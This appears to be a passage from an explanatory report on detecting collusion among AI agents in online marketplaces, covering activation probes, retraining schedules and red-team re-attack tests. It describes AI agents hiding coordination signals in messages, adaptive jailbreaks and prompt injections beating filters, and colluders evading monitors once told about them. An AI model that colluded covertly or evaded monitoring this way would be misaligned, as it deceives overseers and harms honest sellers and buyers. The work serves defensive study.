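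Rose and colleagues trained their probes on simulated committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then tested the probes, without retraining, on blackjack games in which colluding agents hid signals in public messages. For each of four open models, the best method reached an AUC between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read only the messages, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs even after seeing examples from the probes' training data.

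These figures describe the best of several methods for each model, but no method was best on every task, and a platform would have to choose one before knowing which kind of collusion it faced. The probes also transferred only partly to environments where collusion emerged without instructions. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a monitor that searched their messages for an open agreement would have missed nearly all of the collusion.

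Agents that know about the monitor may also score differently. According to Rose and colleagues, a follow-up by Das and colleagues found that when colluding agents knew about the monitor, the probes still ranked them above honest agents in most cases, but a fixed threshold could catch far fewer of them. Suppose honest agents normally score 0.5 and colluding agents 0.9, and both scores fall by 0.3. The colluding agents still score higher, but a threshold of 0.7 no longer catches any of them. A platform would need to recheck its threshold regularly using agents whose behaviour it knows.

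Activations are harder for a ring to edit than reviews. But its operator could tell each agent that the other nineteen are trusted partners who deserve five stars. An agent that accepts this may process the task as an ordinary recommendation, and a probe trained on deliberate collusion might miss it. Rose and colleagues' main tests used agents instructed to collude, so they don't show whether a probe would detect this case.

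The method also requires access that most marketplaces lack. On ERC-8004, agents can run on anyone's computers, and a marketplace whose agents call a commercial model over the internet sees only the output. The marketplace could require every agent to run on the marketplace's servers, but that would exclude sellers who use closed models or can't share their clients' data. It could instead make hosting optional and give more weight to ratings from hosted agents, although honest agents hosted elsewhere would then have less influence.

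## Testing a detector's lifetime and setting the retraining schedule

Before a detector goes live, its operator can attack it in simulation to estimate how long a ring would need to get past it. That estimate sets the deadline for the next version. The example is again the translators' marketplace, with a detector that scores groups on density, reciprocity and timing.

### Running the test

The operator first writes down what it assumes the ring knows. In this example, the ring knows the three signals from a help page and can see which of its accounts the marketplace deletes, but not any scores. If the operator is unsure, it should assume the ring knows more.

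The simulated ring then needs a budget of queries, accounts, money and days, or it may find an evasion that no real ring could afford. If each of 100 iterations used up 100 accounts at $20 each, a real ring would pay $200,000 for a fraud that brings in about $3,000 a month. The budget here is 300 accounts, $6,000, no queries and six rounds of 14 days. Each round has ten trials, which use up five accounts each.

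Next the operator runs a re-attack test against the frozen detector, as Tian and Rizoiu did. It repeats the test several times from each of several starting behaviours, because training involves chance. After every round it records the miss rate, with the threshold set so that the detector flags 1% of honest accounts. In a sample of 2,000 audited honest accounts, that means 20 false alarms, so few that the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%.

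The table shows invented results for three starts.

| Starting behaviour | Miss rate before the search | After round 2 | After round 4 | After round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from deleted rings | 15% | 22% | 31% | 44% |
| Language model imitating honest sellers | 35% | 43% | 52% | 60% |
| Behaviour that beat the previous detector | 20% | 33% | 46% | 57% |

If the ring can operate once half its accounts survive, the language-model start reaches that level after round 4. The average of the three starts reaches it only after round 6. The operator should plan for four rounds, because a real ring can choose the start that works best.

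Tian and Rizoiu also offer a way to choose which behaviours to test first. They trained a model to copy each group's posting habits, then measured the distance between groups by how differently their models behaved in the same situations, which requires no labels. Across 18 pairs of groups, a detector trained on one group tended to do worse on the other when the distance was larger (a rank correlation of −0.58). But the accounts run by Russia's military intelligence agency, most of which the static detector missed, were the closest match to another Russian operation in the training data. Testers could therefore start with the most distant behaviours, but would still need to test the closer ones.

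### Converting rounds into days

The four rounds contain 40 trials and use up 200 accounts, which cost $4,000. The human broker from the earlier model spends the same amount but needs 20 rounds for the 40 trials. If replacement accounts must be 60 days old before their ratings count, and noticing the detector and spreading the lesson take no time, the broker needs 20 × 14 + 60 = 340 days and the agents need 4 × 14 + 60 = 116 days.

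| Ring | Search | Ageing of replacements | Adaptation time | Cost of trial accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human broker | 280 days | 60 days | 340 days | $4,000 |
| Agents | 56 days | 60 days | 116 days | $4,000 |
| Agents with aged accounts in stock | 56 days | None | 56 days | $4,000 |
| Agents with one-minute score queries | 4 minutes | 60 days | 60 days | None |
| Agents with aged accounts and score queries | 4 minutes | None | 4 minutes | None |

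The 116-day figure applies to an unprepared ring. If the agents stock aged accounts in advance, they need only the 56 days of the search. Even without a stock, they could open replacements on the day the search begins and be ready after 60 days. Because an operator can't tell whether an unknown ring has a stock, the operator should plan for 56 days.

Score queries shorten the search to four minutes, but a ring without aged accounts still has to wait 60 days, so the age rule gives some protection if scores leak. A ring with both score queries and aged accounts adapts before the operator could do anything, and no retraining schedule helps.

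Doubling the price of an account would make the search twice as expensive but no longer, so fewer searches would be worthwhile. The ring spends $4,000 on trials and another $400 on twenty replacement members, so at $100 a day it has to operate for 44 days to recover the money. If a new detector stops it after 30 days, it loses $1,400 even though its search succeeded. That protection weakens if the ring can sell what it learned, because ten rings sharing the cost of the trials would pay $400 each.

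The number of rounds is the least certain input. The search would take 42 days if a cleverer adversary needed only three rounds, and 112 days if evading the detector took eight.

### Setting the interval

With a 56-day estimate, the operator might deploy a new detector every 45 days. The 11-day margin is thin because a three-round search takes 42 days, so an operator with enough staff should choose a shorter interval.

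Retraining interrupts a ring's search only if it changes which behaviours pass. A detector retrained on the same signals and mostly the same accounts may pass nearly the same behaviours, in which case the ring can continue from where it was. The operator can check by running the most successful behaviours from the re-attack test against the new version. If they still pass, the ring has kept most of its progress, and the operator should count the 56 days from the earlier launch.

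Retraining also takes time. If labelling, training and deployment take ten days, a detector that goes live on day 45 has learned only from data up to day 35. By day 35 the ring has finished two of its four rounds, so the data do not contain the behaviour that will succeed. Adding the simulated adversary's successful behaviours to the training data partly fills that gap.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining schedules in 3,933 simulated runs that included such delays. One policy retrained at fixed intervals, and the others retrained when errors rose or when there was a statistical sign that the data had changed. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings and the data changed once, abruptly or gradually, accuracy on artificial data was roughly 9 to 16 percentage points higher with the fixed schedule. The error trigger had used most of its retrainings on noise before the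 change, and the statistical trigger often missed gradual change. On a set of transaction records that Dasari screened for the study, the statistical trigger used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings.

When the data alternated between two states, trigger-based retraining performed best. A ring could produce that pattern by switching between two habits, so an operator should keep examples of old rings in the training data. The simulation also exposed a scheduling fault. If the system allows only one retraining at a time and each takes 35 days, a 30-day schedule skips every second date, and the detector changes every 60 days instead of the intended 30.

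These results favour a fixed schedule, but the simulation gave the operator the correct label for every case immediately, and its data changed independently of the model. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) allowed for late labels and found that an adaptive policy outperformed a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. Both findings are compatible with retraining at a fixed interval at the latest, and earlier if a reserve detector begins to disagree with the active one. The re-attack test predicts how fast the miss rate should climb, so if the disagreement on day 14 is as large as the test predicted for day 42, the real ring is adapting faster than the simulated one and the operator should not wait for the scheduled retraining.

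A detector also loses accuracy when nobody is attacking it. Tian and Rizoiu trained detectors on influence campaigns from 2018 to 2020 and tested them on campaigns from 2021. When they left out the 2020 training data, the static detector's F1 score fell from 0.74 to 0.55. The detector trained against a population of simulated agents fell only from 0.86 to 0.79, so that kind of training may allow a longer interval between retrainings.

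### What retraining is worth

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes. Over T periods, the total cost is

eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period)

where N is the number of decisions per period, e is the cost of one mistake, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by eN. They also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the cheapest schedule, r* ≤ T − √(α/L). Here L is the most that one more period of data can change a model's error rate.

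In the marketplace, suppose five rings like the translators' would together divert $15,000 a month if the detector missed them all, so eN is $15,000. Suppose also that a month's newer data changes the miss rate by at most ten points. If retraining costs $6,000, α is 0.4, √(0.4/0.1) is 2, and the operator should retrain at most ten times in twelve months. The 45-day interval means eight retrainings, which is within the limit. At $60,000 per retraining the limit is five, but five would cost $300,000, and the rings could divert only $180,000 in a year. A schedule within the limit can therefore still waste money. At that price, the operator would do better to slow the rings' feedback than to retrain.

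### Which side in effect moves first

Research on how people adapt to a decision rule usually assumes that the platform moves first by publishing or deploying the rule, and people then respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on how often each side updates. They describe the contest as a Stackelberg game, an economics term for a game in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The side that updates more slowly is in effect the leader, because the other side can fully adjust before the slower one moves again.

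Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers write whatever passes it. If it retrains every few hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, passing today's filter is useless, so they have to choose messages that will do well after the filter has reacted to them.

Moving second is never a disadvantage in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the marketplace can check only one of two signals, timing or reciprocity, and the ring can disguise only one. Whichever side moves second can respond to the other's choice, so the ring would disguise the signal being checked, or the marketplace would check the one left undisguised.

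Zrnic and colleagues also prove that both sides can gain when the platform moves second. In one of their models, a platform predicts each person's quality from measurements that people can inflate by up to B units. Suppose B is 3, the true relationship has a strength of 1 and there is no random noise. If the platform moves first, people inflate by all three units. Expecting this, the platform gives the measurement a weight of only 0.1, so people gain 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the platform's loss is 0.45. If people move first, they know that heavy inflation would make the platform cut the weight, so they inflate by only one unit. The platform then uses a weight of 0.5, people gain 0.5 and the platform's loss falls to 0.25. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

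They prove a similar result for logistic regression, a common method for sorting cases into two classes, in a model where only the undeserving can disguise themselves. Neither side does worse when the platform follows, and in some cases both do better. In simulations with a fixed limit on disguise, however, the advantage disappeared when 90% of the cases were genuine. Most sellers on a working marketplace are honest, so the benefit there may be small. The calculation also leaves out third parties. In the numerical example, people gain more from inflating their measurements when the platform follows, so an honest seller competing with them for the same buyers would presumably lose more.

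If the marketplace retrains every 45 days, it moves much faster than the broker, who needs 280 days to search. The broker then has to find a way of working that will survive several new detectors, and most of the rules of thumb that brokers use on Amazon probably wouldn't. Against agents that adapt in four minutes, the marketplace is in effect the leader, and retraining every 30 days instead of every 45 would make no difference. It has to choose a detector that still performs acceptably after the ring has responded as well as it can. In the re-attack test, where the miss rate levels off therefore matters more than how many rounds it takes to get there. That is another reason to prefer signals that are hard to change.

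Slower feedback can reverse the order again, because agents that get one verdict a month can't usefully update every minute. Agents with a 56-day search fall in between. The proofs assume a large gap between the two speeds, and 45 and 56 days are too close to meet that assumption.

Zrnic and colleagues also assume that the agents update at a fixed pace. If agents could choose their pace, and both sides preferred to lead, each would have a reason to wait for the other. The platform in their model also learns from correctly labelled data after every move, so a marketplace that retrains weekly on wrong labels isn't really following the ring in their sense.

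### A simulated adversary that is too weak

The test overestimates a detector's lifetime if a real ring searches better than the simulated one. Two studies of defences for language-model agents show how large the error can be. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested safety filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. A filter that stopped nearly every attack from a fixed set failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studied instructions hidden in the text that an agent reads. The defences that looked strongest on a fixed set of attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That rate comes from 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate on ordinary cases would be lower.

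The easiest way to recognise a weak simulated adversary is to test it against a retired detector. If real rings got past last year's detector in about 70 days and the simulated adversary never does, it is too weak to be a useful test of this year's. The adversary may also be too weak if the miss rate rises sharply when the operator doubles its budget or lets a stronger model plan the trials.

Testing from a single starting behaviour also makes a detector look more durable than it is, as the published re-attack tests showed for the detector trained against only one kind of agent. An operator who sees very different results from two starting behaviours should test more of them, since the worst one may still be untested.

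### Retraining on labels the ring has influenced

When many operators train the next version of a detector, they label every account the current version didn't flag as honest. Suppose 100 accounts collude and the current version misses 60 of them, the ones using the newest methods. The training data then label those 60 accounts honest and only the other 40 colluding, so the new detector learns to treat the newest methods as a sign of honesty. Each retraining makes this worse, although accuracy measured on the same labels may improve.

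The operator can check for contaminated training labels by testing each new detector on an audited set of accounts, which staff have investigated independently and kept out of the training data. If the new detector scores better on the routine labels but worse on the audited set, the routine labels are probably contaminated. A fall in the number of flags while the reserve detector's count stays level also suggests contamination.

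More retraining is then the wrong response. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats retraining, alerting staff and returning to an earlier model as separate actions with separate costs. Returning to the previous detector quickly removes what the current one learned from incorrect labels, but the ring may already know how to evade that version, so this only gives staff time to correct the labels.

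### Monitors that detect the test and not the collusion

A detector can also do well because the simulated colluders differ from the honest accounts in some way unrelated to colluding. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found three such faults in tests of collusion monitors, including the probes that Rose and colleagues trained on agents' internal activations.

The researchers simulated 2,500 committee discussions, each with three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The agents talked for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents had a secret instruction to push the other option, and usually a private channel as well. In 412 of these, all the agents with the secret instruction voted for that option. The researchers also ran 1,476 discussions in which a board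 reviewed computer code.

One fault in earlier tests was that they scored discussions after the vote. A rule that checked only whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUC of 0.990 in separating successful collusion from honest discussions, but it detected nothing before the vote. Two language models that read the conversation scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. The equivalent mistake on a marketplace would be to count only rings that had reached the top of the search results. A detector could then score well by looking at search position, but it would flag a ring only after the damage was done. The remedy is to score every attempt, including failed ones, at a date before the ring gets what it wants.

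The next fault is that every colluder in earlier tests had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The published probe could not tell them from colluders (an AUC of 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5). A reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. When they trained a new probe with refusers among the honest examples, it separated the two groups perfectly. But its AUC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing, so most of its success had come from recognising the instruction.

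Some trace of the decision itself remained after the instruction was removed. Another probe, trained on agents that had all received the same offer and chosen freely whether to join, still reached 0.73. When used as an alarm before the vote, its best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, so it is not yet very useful.

A re-attack test on ratings can go wrong in the same way if one program generates the colluding accounts while the honest ones come from real records, because the detector may learn to recognise the program. Mohsin and Rahman suggest checking for this by training a simple classifier on trivial features. Theirs used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUC of 0.88, and from refusers with an AUC of 0.54. Tian and Rizoiu checked their own simulation by passing the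 honest accounts' posts through the same text generator as the fake accounts' posts. Their main results changed by at most two percentage points, which suggests that their detectors were not relying on the generator's style.

The remaining fault is comparing monitors that have access to different information. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the probe that detected the instruction. The public discussion contained little evidence, so the gap does not show that the text monitors analysed it poorly. For the same reason, a marketplace detector with payment records may outperform one with only ratings, and improving the second detector's software would not close the gap.

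The researchers also found that a threshold doesn't carry over well from one task to another. A threshold set for 1% false alarms on the committee task produced 2.5% on code review, and one set on code review produced 4.0% on the committee task. When the researchers told the agents that a monitor was watching, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%, and it fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. An operator should therefore reset the threshold on current honest accounts at every retraining, or the miss rates of successive detectors won't be comparable.

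In these experiments, the agents were told to collude. On published examples of uninstructed collusion, the researchers' probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because the agents had discussed their plans openly. One person wrote all the scenarios, and none involved ratings. The size of each fault on a real marketplace is unknown, but running each check is far less of a burden than relying on a detector that has only learned to recognise its own test scenarios.
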